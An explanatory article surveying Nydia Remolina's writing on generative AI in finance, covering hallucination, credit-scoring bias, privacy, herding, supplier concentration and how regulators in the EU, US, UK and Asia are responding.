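# Nydia Remolina on generative AI in finance: risks and regulatory responses

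## Who is Nydia Remolina, and why treat generative AI in finance separately?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, computer code or other data from patterns learned in training. Financial firms had used other kinds of AI for years, largely to score borrowers and flag odd transactions, before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush to find uses for generative AI. Nydia Remolina, an assistant professor of law at Singapore Management University, has written since 2023 about what generative AI changes for banks and their customers and whether financial regulators have suitable rules for it.

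Remolina worked at a bank before she began researching AI. According to her curriculum vitae, Singapore Management University's *Nydia Remolina* (2026), she joined the Colombian group Bancolombia in 2010 as a lawyer for its treasury and derivatives business, then managed its regulation and policy affairs from 2011 to 2015. She took a master's degree at Stanford, with a thesis on whether new capital requirements make Colombian loans more expensive, and practised at a New York law firm. In 2017 she advised the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies, on financial regulation, and returned to Bancolombia as legal adviser on digital transformation, a post she held until 2021. She began working in Singapore in 2019, researching AI governance, and has been an assistant professor at Singapore Management University since January 2022. She is also completing a doctorate in Zurich on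 systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads and impairs the whole financial system, and one of its three papers concerns AI.

### The writings

Her work on AI in lending started with predictive systems. A 2022 working paper covers algorithmic credit scoring, in which lenders use AI models to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Its abstract, which the advocacy group Public Citizen reposted, raises concerns about discrimination in lending and borrowers' limited control over the result. Her chapter on AI and financial stability appears in *Artificial intelligence in finance* (2023), which she edited with Aurelio Gurrea-Martínez.

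She turned to generative AI in November 2023 with a six-page article in Spanish for the *Law Journal* (2023) of Asobanca, Ecuador's banking association. It outlines the possible benefits and the main dangers, and cites a longer academic paper as forthcoming. That paper, *Generative AI in finance* (2024), came out in *Law, Ethics and Technology* in March 2024. It describes the ethical and legal risks and proposes a way to deal with them.

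In February 2025 she turned from the risks of generative AI to its regulation. *Mapping GenAI regulation in finance and bridging the gaps* (2025), published in a journal of the consultancy Capco, compares the United States, the European Union, Singapore and China. *AI governance and algorithmic auditing in financial institutions* (2025) followed in June and covers structured checks of AI systems against stated standards, with Singapore as the case. A working paper from the same year examines how different countries compensate customers whom fraudsters have tricked into making a payment.

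### Predictive AI, generative AI and foundation models

A predictive model takes existing data and returns a score, a category or a forecast. In *AI Governance and Risk Management*, slides for a talk in Luxembourg, Remolina (2025) gives an example from HSBC, where a proprietary algorithm analysed data from various sources to determine whether a person was suitable for a credit card. Such a system gives a narrow answer, and if the model forecasts default, the bank can later check its forecasts against whether borrowers defaulted.

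Generative AI can produce text that has no single correct version to compare it with, such as an email. SouthState Bank in the United States, one of the examples in the Asobanca article, trained a company version of ChatGPT that employees use to look up bank policies, draft emails and summarise meetings. Remolina's article compares predictive and generative models in a table, which she credits to ChatGPT and herself. According to the table, predictive models forecast outcomes from historical data, while generative models produce new samples that resemble their training data, and are usually more complex and need more data.

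Foundation models are large general-purpose models, usually built by an outside company, on which many firms build their own applications. Morgan Stanley's wealth-management arm is an early example. In August 2023, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa (2023) reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a staff note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that the bank would use OpenAI's technology with its own data to give financial advisers insights into companies, sectors and markets. OpenAI supplies the model, while the bank supplies the data and is accountable to the client. According to Nassr (2023), in an OECD paper of the same title, financial firms tend to run restricted versions of such models behind their own firewalls or in a private cloud to keep control of their data and comply with existing privacy and security rules.

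The best-known foundation models are large language models, which work on text. As Shabsigh and Boukherouaa explain, the model first converts words into vectors (lists of numbers) and adds information about their order. A step called self-attention then weighs how relevant each word in the passage is to every other. The model repeats this through many layers. The last layer gives a probability for each word that could come next, and the model generates text one word at a time. This procedure doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true, so a fluent answer about a mortgage can be false.

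Generative and predictive AI often work together. The Asobanca article describes fraud detection with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and a second learns to distinguish them from real data. A bank trains the pair until the first network can produce synthetic transactions that resemble ordinary customer behaviour. It then uses these to train its fraud detector, a predictive model that learns what normal spending looks like and flags payments that depart from it.

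### What financial firms do with it

Remolina's 2025 article gives four main examples of generative AI in finance. JPMorgan Chase, on its account, creates synthetic transaction data to train fraud detection without exposing real customer records. Mastercard simulates fraudulent activity and uses the results to predict suspicious patterns. The Chinese payments company Ant runs Maxiaocai, an AI financial manager that summarises financial reports, explains jargon in plain language and gives tailored investment advice. Zest AI, which sells credit-underwriting software, uses generative models to analyse and produce alternative data about borrowers for lenders who do not want to rely on traditional credit scores alone.

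The last of these is an awkward example of generative AI, because deciding who gets a loan is a standard predictive task, and Remolina's short description does not make clear what the generative part contributes. This matters a little because much of her argument depends on distinguishing generative from predictive AI.

The numbers in the examples need more care. Ant's product had a claimed 70 million monthly users by August 2024, 45% of them in China's smaller cities. Zest AI's models supposedly raised loan approvals for historically underserved groups by 15–20%. But Remolina cites an announcement by MeridianLink, a business partner of Zest, for the Zest figure, Mastercard itself for the Mastercard figures, and a LinkedIn post for the JPMorgan description. These are sales claims, and even if they are accurate, they leave a good deal open. A rise in approvals, for instance, doesn't show how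 many of the new borrowers repaid.

Mastercard has reportedly cut false positives, meaning legitimate transactions that its system wrongly flags, "by up to 200%". Remolina repeats the figure without comment, but it cannot be literally right, because a fall of 100% would already leave none. Perhaps the company measured the drop against the new, lower level. If false positives fell from 300 to 100, the drop would be 200% of the new figure but only 67% of the old one.

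Official surveys are a better guide to adoption across a whole market. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of responding firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Foundation models made up 17% of reported uses, but this figure does not measure how many firms had adopted generative AI.

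Even the 75% figure depends heavily on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a different survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with 16% of firms across the economy. The gap between the two figures probably reflects both firm size, since larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, and the inclusion of real estate firms. The Bank and the FCA have since run another survey, open to firms until 31 July 2026. It covers generative AI and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence (Whittaker, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*).

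The direction of change in financial firms' use of generative AI is clearer than the current level of use. In late 2023 Nassr found deployment slow and mostly confined to the back and middle office, away from customers. Remolina's 2024 paper likewise describes institutions as "starting with internal uses". The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2025), reported from a 2024 workshop of 38 experts that firms increasingly used language models to communicate with the public as well. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving from classical machine learning towards generative and increasingly autonomous systems. Remolina's remark in early 2025 that implementation was still experimental has therefore quickly become outdated.

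In their 2023 IMF note, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa reasoned that generative AI produces text and does not make decisions, so it should be used for advice and analysis, with people deciding and taking responsibility. That boundary is much harder to maintain with an agentic system that can act on its own output.

### The turtle and the financial adviser

In the 2024 paper, Remolina contrasts a model that writes financial advice with one that draws a turtle, and argues that the two affect society differently. The same model could do both, but a badly drawn turtle does little harm, while a customer who acts on bad advice may lose savings, and the firm behind the advice may have breached a duty to that customer. Her thesis is that the challenges of AI depend heavily on the context in which people implement and use a model, so the debate about generative AI has to be specific to context and sector.

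Her second reason for treating the subject separately is that, as she saw it, scholars and most policymakers who had looked at AI in finance had focused on predictive AI. In the Asobanca article, she says that no jurisdiction's rules or guidelines on AI in financial services distinguished between predictive and generative systems. She thinks they should, because the two have different capabilities and uses, and so raise different legal and ethical problems. Her example is credit, where a predictive model can repeat the prejudices in past lending data. A generative model can also produce synthetic data that later models train on, which may compound the bias.

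Hardly anyone would dispute the point of the turtle example, but it is less obvious that finance is the right unit for regulation. In Asobanca's journal, Remolina also compares financial advice with creative content for marketing. She argues that advice needs stricter governance because it involves fiduciary duties to act in the client's interest and can have wide social and economic consequences. But a bank does both, so in this comparison the risk depends on the use, and the sector is only a rough proxy for it. She partly concedes this in her 2025 article, where she separates fraud detection, which poses no immediate risk to financial stability, from algorithmic trading, which might. Her case for finance-specific law has to account for these differences within finance.

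### A first attempt?

Remolina calls the 2024 paper "a first attempt" at mapping the ethical and legal risks of generative AI in finance. Taken broadly, that claim is too strong, because the IMF note had appeared seven months earlier. The note compares generative AI with older machine learning and covers privacy, bias, false output, synthetic data, explainability, cybersecurity and financial stability. The OECD paper of December 2023 covers many of the same topics and adds competition and accountability. It also recommends that policymakers work within a "contextual, proportional and risk-based framework", which is close to the thesis about the turtle. In Singapore, Project MindForge, an initiative of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, had published a generative AI risk framework for finance in November 2023.

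She knew the IMF note. The Asobanca article cites it on confidentiality and on the danger that many firms will follow the same AI-generated reports. The other two documents probably came too late to shape her paper, which that article already lists as forthcoming in 2023. In her abstract, she also writes "most policy discussions", which leaves room for exceptions. She appears to have been early among legal scholars in trying to cover the whole sector, after economists and policy staff at international bodies had already covered many of the issues.

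Remolina adds a lawyer's questions about which rule applies now and whether anyone can enforce it. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa write for supervisors, and they close by asking for human oversight, more expertise at the authorities, and regulation that evolves over time. On bias in lending, Remolina's account of how prejudice gets into a model, through training data and through the prompts people write, is close to the IMF's. But she also observes that the EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk without dealing with generative AI in lending, and that the fairness measures MAS suggests to lenders are not mandatory.

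She treats AI suppliers the same way. The IMF note warns that a few AI providers could become too big to fail. Remolina adds that these providers are outside financial supervision, so a financial authority concerned about them may have no power over them. The note also lists deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio or video, among the threats to cybersecurity. Remolina asks how the law should divide the resulting loss between the bank and the customer who authorised the payment.

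## Which risks does Remolina identify, and how does each arise?

In her 2025 article, Remolina lists false output, opacity, unfair decisions, leaks of private data, market instability, copyright infringement and poor "value alignment". She treats AI-aided fraud by outsiders separately. She gives most of these risks only a short paragraph, without showing how they unfold or how common they are. Much of that detail has to come from her earlier work on lending and from other people's tests.

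### Financial hallucination

A hallucination is false or misleading output that reads like fact, and Remolina calls it a "financial hallucination" when it occurs in a financial service. She expects these hallucinations to cause harm through wrong advice from chatbots and wrong assessments of risk.

A bank's chatbot might tell a customer that there is no penalty for withdrawing a 12-month deposit early, when the terms say the customer would forfeit 60 days' interest. If the customer then withdraws HK$100,000 that was earning 3% a year, they lose about HK$490. That mistake shows up on a statement, but one inside the bank may not. For example, a model might summarise a small company's accounts for a loan officer and give its debt coverage ratio (income divided by debt payments) as 1.4, when it is really 1.1. The bank's minimum is 1.2, so the officer approves the loan. The wrong figure then goes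 into the report that managers use to judge the whole loan book, and they have no particular reason to recheck the accounts.

A chatbot may also present outdated information as current, which causes similar harm. Examples in MoneySense's *Using AI for investing*, a consumer guide from Singapore, include old pension contribution rates and incorrect product fees.

One defence is a guardrail, a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested four open-source guardrails on financial material. The researchers, nearly all at the financial-data company Bloomberg, used 10,400 user inputs and 7,340 system outputs from four exercises in which participants tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators labelled 5,898 inputs and 772 outputs unsafe under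 a list of risks written for investment firms. The team ran each guardrail with its original instructions and again with these financial risks added. It also tested the guardrails on 649 ordinary business questions that should not have been flagged.

| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught (original → expanded instructions) | Unsafe outputs caught | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
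| Llama Guard | 7% → 2% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% → 23% | 12% → 13% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% → 22% | 11% → 12% | 0.5% → 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% → 35% | 2% → 25% | 0% → 32.8% |

The expanded instructions made a large difference only to ShieldGemma, which then flagged a third of the ordinary questions, making it nearly unusable for a bank. Almost all the guardrails failed to flag "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the US stock market.

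The guardrails screen for risky content, such as personal investment advice or confidential information. A polite but false sentence about a deposit may contain neither, so these figures are not hallucination rates. The closest category to hallucination is content built on a false premise, and the guardrails caught between 4% and 16% of those inputs under their original instructions. All four guardrails date from 2023 or 2024, so a bank could probably build something better now. Bloomberg sells technology to financial firms, so it has an interest in whether they need specialised tools.

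Still, the result fits Remolina's argument that context matters. Gehrmann and colleagues point to a general safety benchmark that accepts financial advice as long as the model adds a disclaimer. A disclaimer may not be enough for an investment adviser with a legal duty to serve the client's interest.

Other controls are meant to prevent the false statement before it reaches a filter. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* describes trials in which ten banks worked on 15 uses, chosen from more than 40 proposals. Some banks instructed a chatbot to answer only from text they supplied, and to refuse if the answer wasn't there. Several used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and passes them to the model. The chatbot can then cite the paragraph behind its answer, so a customer can check the withdrawal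 penalty.

One bank reduced the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses each word. This makes odd inventions less likely, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, a low temperature makes it repeat that answer more consistently. Another bank found that product names in its training data were causing errors, so it had the model write placeholders that a live database then filled in. For prices and product terms, this is more reliable than lowering the temperature because the model no longer generates them.

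Banks reportedly cut the time needed to prepare suspicious-transaction reports and case narratives by 30–80%, and users rated 86% of outputs favourably. In one trial, training on 1,000 examples raised a model's scores for drafting such reports from below 0.02 to above 0.86 out of 1. But those scores measure how much the wording overlaps with reports by human experts, so a draft that gets one payment wrong could still score very well. The Authority suggests measuring chatbots' hallucination rate, but its summary of business outcomes gives time savings and user ratings instead. It also calls careful prompting "a mitigation, not a guarantee".

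### Opacity and bias

Remolina's main evidence on bias comes from her 2022 working paper on credit scoring, which deals with predictive AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Regulating Credit-Scoring AI* (2022), she begins with the difficulty of seeing how a lender reached its decision, since lenders protect their algorithms as trade secrets and even the owners of some models cannot fully interpret them. A rejected applicant may be entitled to a credit report but still not learn how the lender used it. Without that information, the applicant cannot work out how to improve the score or whether there are grounds for a discrimination claim.

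Many fair-lending rules try to prevent discrimination by keeping characteristics such as race and gender out of the model. Remolina tested this approach on about 17,000 observations of loan applicants, using both traditional and alternative data. *Financial regulation in the age of AI* (SMU City Perspectives, 2022) reports that controlling the inputs did not prevent unfair discrimination, because other variables reflected the excluded characteristic. The article does not give the size of the disparity.

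In an invented example, 80 of 100 applicants in one group own a certain phone, but only 40 of 100 in another group do. A lender deletes every field that records group membership, then approves everyone who owns the phone. It still accepts 80 people from the first group and 40 from the second. If the lender also removes the phone data, its model may pick up much the same pattern from postcodes or spending.

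A gap in approvals does not by itself prove unfairness, since phone owners might be better at repaying. But if 70 people in each group would have repaid, the lender has refused at least 30 good borrowers in the second group and possibly none in the first. The lender would struggle to discover this, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Remolina's proposals respond to both problems. She wants regulators to make lenders test their models' results periodically and correct any discrimination they find. She would also let lenders make some loans to people with low scores in a supervised experiment, to supply the missing repayment data for groups with little credit history. She proposes giving borrowers a right to know the algorithm's outcome, including its inferences about them, so that they can check and challenge a decision. The abstract, on the Consumer Law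 & Policy Blog, also includes proposals for the same rules for all lenders that use algorithmic scoring and more data sharing under a financial regulator's control.

Testing seems the more powerful of the two main remedies, since a right to know helps only the borrowers who use it. But to compare results across groups, someone has to know who belongs to each group, and some rules bar lenders from requesting that information.

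The proxy problem also affects generative AI and may well get worse. A lender using a conventional scoring model can at least delete a column from the data, but a language model that reads an application letter takes in the applicant's name, school, neighbourhood and style of English along with the rest of the text.

Outcome testing can also be used on generative AI, because it doesn't require understanding how the model works internally. One bank in the Hong Kong trials asked its chatbot pairs of questions that differed in one demographic detail. It masked that detail in the replies and assessed more than 500 results for similarity, clarity and tone. A test like this can detect a chatbot that gives worse answers to people who state their age, but it could miss one that responds to clues about age elsewhere in the conversation.

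The Authority also recommends a filter that removes loaded words before a question reaches the model. In its example, the filter changes "an elderly retiree" into a person with "a low-risk tolerance and fixed income". This removes the reference to age but adds a stereotype about older people to the question, so a wealthy 75-year-old who likes risk would get advice meant for a cautious person on a fixed income.

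Several banks addressed opacity by asking models to explain their outputs. In one credit trial, the model wrote out its reasoning step by step, comparing the applicant's revenue and debt coverage ratio with the bank's thresholds, so that loan officers could check it. This is useful if the officer also checks the figures against the accounts, because a neat explanation can contain a hallucinated ratio. The steps a model writes down also may not be the ones that produced its decision.

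### Privacy, copyright and value alignment

The privacy risk Remolina describes can arise when an employee pastes a client's file into a public chatbot to get a summary. This sends the client's details to another company, perhaps without any guarantee about how that company will store or use them. The client loses privacy, and the bank may have broken the law. If the file concerns an unannounced takeover, the leak could also help someone trade on inside information. Remolina adds that training data may also contain sensitive financial information.

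Remolina thinks smaller institutions are more exposed because they cannot afford to develop their own models, which would give them better control over data. Her worry was reasonable, but firms have options between a public chatbot and a model built from scratch. One bank in Hong Kong adapted Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, and the trials gave banks access to a shared supercomputing centre. Banks also masked names and identity numbers, or replaced account numbers with random tokens and kept the key elsewhere. Small firms still need staff who can set this up, so her concern applies more to expertise than to the cost of building a model.

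Remolina sees a copyright risk in developers training many models on proprietary financial analyses and reports without permission. She uses "value alignment" to mean keeping AI-generated decisions in line with human values and ethical standards, and she fears that overly risky or deceptive financial strategies could damage trust in institutions and even the stability of the financial system.

### Herding and market integrity

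Herding occurs when many investors make the same move because they follow the same signal or one another. Remolina, citing the IMF note by Shabsigh and Boukherouaa, argues that overreliance on AI-generated reports could produce herding and mispricing. Suppose several fund managers use the same model to read a company's accounts, and the model overstates the company's debts. The managers sell, and the price falls below what the company is worth. If their systems treat the falling price as more bad news, the managers sell again. This is procyclicality, the tendency of decisions to reinforce booms and busts. Automated trading leaves people less time to notice the original mistake.

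A calculation, not Remolina's, illustrates why a shared model matters. If ten banks use separate models that each misjudge a borrower 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten will misjudge the same borrower about once in ten trillion cases. If they all use one model with the same error rate, they will all misjudge the same borrower once in twenty cases.

Banks make the same number of mistakes on average whether they use separate models or share one. With separate models, at least one bank errs in about 40% of cases, but the others can usually lend where it won't, or buy what it wrongly sells. With a shared model, all the banks make the same mistake together, so none can offset it. Real banks fall in between, because they add their own data, instructions and staff to a common foundation model.

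Banks also can't be expected to avoid the shared model voluntarily. If it errs only 2% of the time, each bank improves its own accuracy by adopting it, but all ten now err together in one case out of fifty. This risk to the system doesn't appear in any single bank's accuracy figures.

Generative AI could also threaten market integrity in more traditional ways. Gehrmann and colleagues list the risk that a system reveals to one trading firm what another has been asking about, or suggests a strategy that would manipulate a price. With their original instructions, the guardrails they tested caught between 16% and 43% of inputs in the misconduct category.

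Central-bank and regulatory economists largely share Remolina's concern about herding. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) connect AI to familiar sources of financial crises, including common exposures and leverage. They single out concentration, model uniformity, difficulty of monitoring, excessive trust and speed. The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (2025), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, wrote a longer report on the subject. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model, in which each institution's best move depends on what it expects the others to do. It finds that AI amplifies existing weaknesses and makes crises faster and more severe.

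Gambacorta (2026) also discusses hallucination, model herding and dependence on large technology companies, but adds a risk missing from Remolina's 2025 list. If AI destroyed many jobs, people who lost their incomes might default on their loans, which could hurt banks even if their own AI worked perfectly.

Experts agree on how generative AI could cause herding, but the size of this plausible risk is unknown. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, complained in November 2024 of a "scarcity of consistent, representative data on AI usage", as quoted in Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024). It said authorities know even less about firms outside or at the edge of financial regulation. Without knowing which firms use which models, and for what decisions, a regulator can't say how close the market is to the example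 of ten banks using one model.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

If many banks rely on one supplier, a technical failure there can interrupt all of them at once. Remolina calls this a new concentration problem and says many foundation-model suppliers are "beyond the reach of financial regulators". In *Interconnectedness and financial stability in the era of artificial intelligence* (2023), she argues that trustworthy AI in finance should include limiting systemic risk, as well as transparency, fairness and human oversight. A lender could pass every fairness test and still depend on the same supplier as all its competitors.

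Her later paper, *Cloud Computing and Financial Stability*, discusses regulatory responses in more detail for cloud computing, the rented computing power and storage on which many financial firms now run. She explains that most countries treat cloud services as outsourcing, so the bank remains responsible and must secure rights to audit the supplier and leave the contract. Singapore and Australia have especially detailed versions of these rules. Another approach treats disruption as an operational risk for which banks need capital.

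The EU and the UK can now regulate some technology suppliers directly, as well as the banks that use them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the UK's critical third parties regime, authorities can designate a technology company as critical to finance, then demand information from it and take enforcement action. It is therefore too sweeping now to describe suppliers in general as "beyond the reach" of regulators, although these powers cover only designated companies. A cloud company might come under supervision while the developer of a model that runs on its machines does not. In Singapore, financial institutions are still responsible for their own cloud risk. Authorities there can designate particular computer systems as critical under the country's cybersecurity law, but they do so for security reasons and keep the designations secret.

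Remolina's main objection to all these regimes is that they assess banks and suppliers one at a time. For example, ten banks that use cloud company A might each have a sensible plan to move to company B if A fails. Each plan might pass an inspection, but if A did fail, all ten banks would move at once, and B might not have room for them. She thinks capital rules don't help much either, because they are backward-looking and based on the assumption that losses hit firms separately. Official designation might even attract more customers to the largest suppliers, if banks take it as a mark of quality.

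She proposes that authorities map dependencies across the whole financial system and require critical cloud suppliers to keep spare capacity. She would also separate the controls for financial customers from the rest of a supplier's systems, and put an authority with its own cloud engineers in charge of coordination. Spare capacity directly addresses the problem of the ten banks, but someone has to pay for machines that are idle most of the time.

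These measures would do less to reduce herding. They would help keep a model running, but an uninterrupted model can still give ten banks the same wrong answer. A regulator would have to compare what the banks' systems recommend, as well as know where those systems run, to detect this.

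## Are existing laws enough for generative AI in finance?

Laws on lending, privacy and payments already apply to a bank that uses generative AI, because they govern what the bank does, whatever software it uses. In a 2025 article, Remolina argues that these laws leave gaps. She says that the rules are scattered across countries and agencies, that general AI laws overlook what is specific to finance, and that rules for banks do nothing about fraudsters who use the same technology against customers.

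### Many rules for one bank

Remolina argues that regulation of AI in finance is fragmented because there is no globally accepted framework. Countries apply their existing rules on privacy, money laundering, cybersecurity and consumer protection, and regulators within a country add their own. Her examples are the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars discrimination in lending and so indirectly requires automated decisions to be fair, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She concludes that banks working across borders face uncertainty and higher costs, particularly over bias, explainability and data protection.

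Suppose, to take an example that isn't in Remolina's paper, that a bank wants to use the same language model to assess personal loans in Ohio and Spain. In Ohio, it must be able to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal. In Spain, the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, so the bank may also need an employee who can review and change the refusal. To test the model for racial bias, the bank would need data on applicants' race, which US rules generally stop lenders from requesting, except for mortgages, and which the GDPR specially protects. The bank therefore needs two sets of procedures for one model, and may struggle to run the most useful bias test in either place.

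The EU has since made that test somewhat easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July extend the legal basis for using personal data in some bias detection.

Oversight has meanwhile become more fragmented inside the United States. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a different framework, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Two similar banks using the same chatbot could now face different questions about it, depending on who supervises them.

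All this is expensive for banks, but it doesn't necessarily leave customers badly protected. A bank can often design its system for the strictest country and use it everywhere. Uniform rules also have a drawback, because a gap in a shared rulebook would affect every country that adopted it, much as ten banks using the same model can all make the same mistake.

Remolina's complaint about fragmentation is also in tension with her wish for rules specific to finance. If every country wrote its own rules for generative AI in finance, a bank operating in Ohio and Spain would have two more sets of rules to reconcile. She proposes a "more harmonized, sector-specific approach". Financial regulators would have to agree on common standards, which took them years for bank capital.

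### The EU AI Act and finance

Remolina argues that general laws are not enough because financial markets are unusually sensitive to failures of data security, risk management and market conduct. Uses within finance also differ, and she contrasts fraud detection with algorithmic trading. She concludes that finance needs more targeted rules and its own means of enforcing them. In her view, the EU's AI Act offers only broad guidance.

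The Act is more specific than that. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but expressly leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. European legislators separated lending from fraud detection in much the way Remolina recommends. Developers of high-risk systems have duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, and banks that use these systems have some duties too.

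Under Article 74 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the authority that already supervises a bank normally also oversees its high-risk AI, if the system is directly connected with a financial service. This answers part of Remolina's objection, because officials who check a bank's credit model should at least understand credit. Banks can also meet some of their obligations under the Act through the internal controls that financial law already requires.

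The finance entries are narrow, however. They cover lending to people, so a model that misreads a company's accounts and causes a bad business loan would usually fall outside them. Trading and investment advice aren't on the list either. If a chatbot recommends a fund, the AI Act mainly requires that the customer know they are talking to a machine. EU securities law requires the recommendation to be suitable. It also requires firms to test their trading algorithms and be able to shut them down.

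Remolina is right that the AI Act alone would not regulate finance well, but securities rules also apply, and she says little about them. Herding is a better example of a gap, because both the AI Act and securities rules mostly place duties on one firm or one system at a time.

The bigger weakness at present is the timetable. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date, which is now in Article 113 of the Act. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A firm that follows those standards will be presumed to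 comply.

Remolina called the Act's finance provisions too general. The most relevant ones don't apply yet, so for another year a borrower rejected by a biased model will have to rely on data protection, consumer credit and equality law.

### Can regulators adapt the old rules?

Many regulators and firms think the existing rules mostly need explaining. Google Cloud's *Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), written with the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, argues for model risk management. Under this approach, a bank tests a model before using it, makes someone responsible for it and monitors how it performs. Banks have done this for years with models that forecast losses or defaults.

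The paper recognises that generative AI needs some regulatory adjustments. It is hard to explain why a language model produced a particular sentence, so the paper recommends that regulators give weight to tests of the output and to "grounding", or tying answers to reliable documents. It also recommends that they clarify what records banks should keep and recognise controls such as continuous monitoring and human review. Google sells AI and cloud services to banks, so it gains if regulators treat the technology as familiar and approve controls that its customers can readily adopt.

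That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Remolina starts from much the same premise, that risk depends on how the AI is used. She concludes that finance needs specific rules for generative AI, while Google and its partner conclude that a flexible procedure can apply light controls to an email assistant and strict ones to a lending system. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for American banks, wanted something similar to the flexible approach. It asked the federal government to clarify how existing guidance on models and outside suppliers applies to AI.

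However, on 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced their model-risk guidance. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC states that generative and agentic AI "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are novel and changing quickly. The new text defines a model as a complex method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a forecast of default but not a drafted email. The guidance is also unenforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

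Google's paper relied heavily on a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) formally replaced. The agencies could have extended the guidance to generative AI but declined, which weakened the argument that regulators could simply adapt the old guidance.

The American agencies now distinguish generative from predictive AI, a distinction Remolina had found missing in 2023, but they used it to exclude generative AI. Her 2025 survey of US law also omits SR 11-7, which was probably the closest thing American banks had to AI rules of their own. Her description of a gap was therefore more accurate after April 2026 than when she published it.

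Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must manage these risks even without guidance. A lender that discriminates with a chatbot still breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But a law against discrimination doesn't specify how often a bank should retest a model that its supplier updates every few weeks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the agencies for leaving bankers to resolve many such problems themselves, especially with agentic AI.

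By September, state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. But a day later, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools they could use.

The OCC's November framework filled some of the gap. It uses "super intelligence" as the government's new name for AI, including today's ordinary systems. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Examiners can look at 16 areas, from a system's permitted uses to the bank's ability to recover when the system fails. They may classify risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments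 could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write drafts.

Remolina could fairly cite the OCC document as support, since it covers finance, is largely about generative AI, and separates uses by their consequences. Google could cite it too, because the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and to build on existing controls. But the document lacks the enforcement Remolina wants. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new expectations for banks and no enforceable standards.

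Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a useful comparison because it has relied on general duties, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In June 2026 the FCA published a review of AI by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. As Banking Dive reported, Mills wrote that when AI moves from recommending to acting, "risks shift from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harms". The review calls for stronger oversight of the whole system and for adapting the regulatory framework as AI becomes more autonomous. Mills thus accepts one of Remolina's main points, that supervising firms one by one can miss system-wide risks.

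Existing consumer protection can also be too slow. Robin Newnham of AFI, a network of financial regulators mostly from developing countries, points out that it has relied heavily on complaints and compensation after harm has occurred. An AI agent that offers expensive short-term loans to people who have overspent could harm thousands of them before the first complaint is settled. Newnham wants supervisors to check such systems before launch, but expects them to do it mostly with existing powers.

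That seems right for rules about results, such as the ban on discriminatory lending, which apply to a language model as readily as to a loan officer. Procedures designed for numerical models need more work. The American agencies' decision to exclude generative AI suggests that they also found such procedures a poor fit for it.

### The Hong Kong deepfake

Even good rules for banks' own AI would not bind a criminal who uses a deepfake. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of a multinational company received a message that seemed to come from its chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million.

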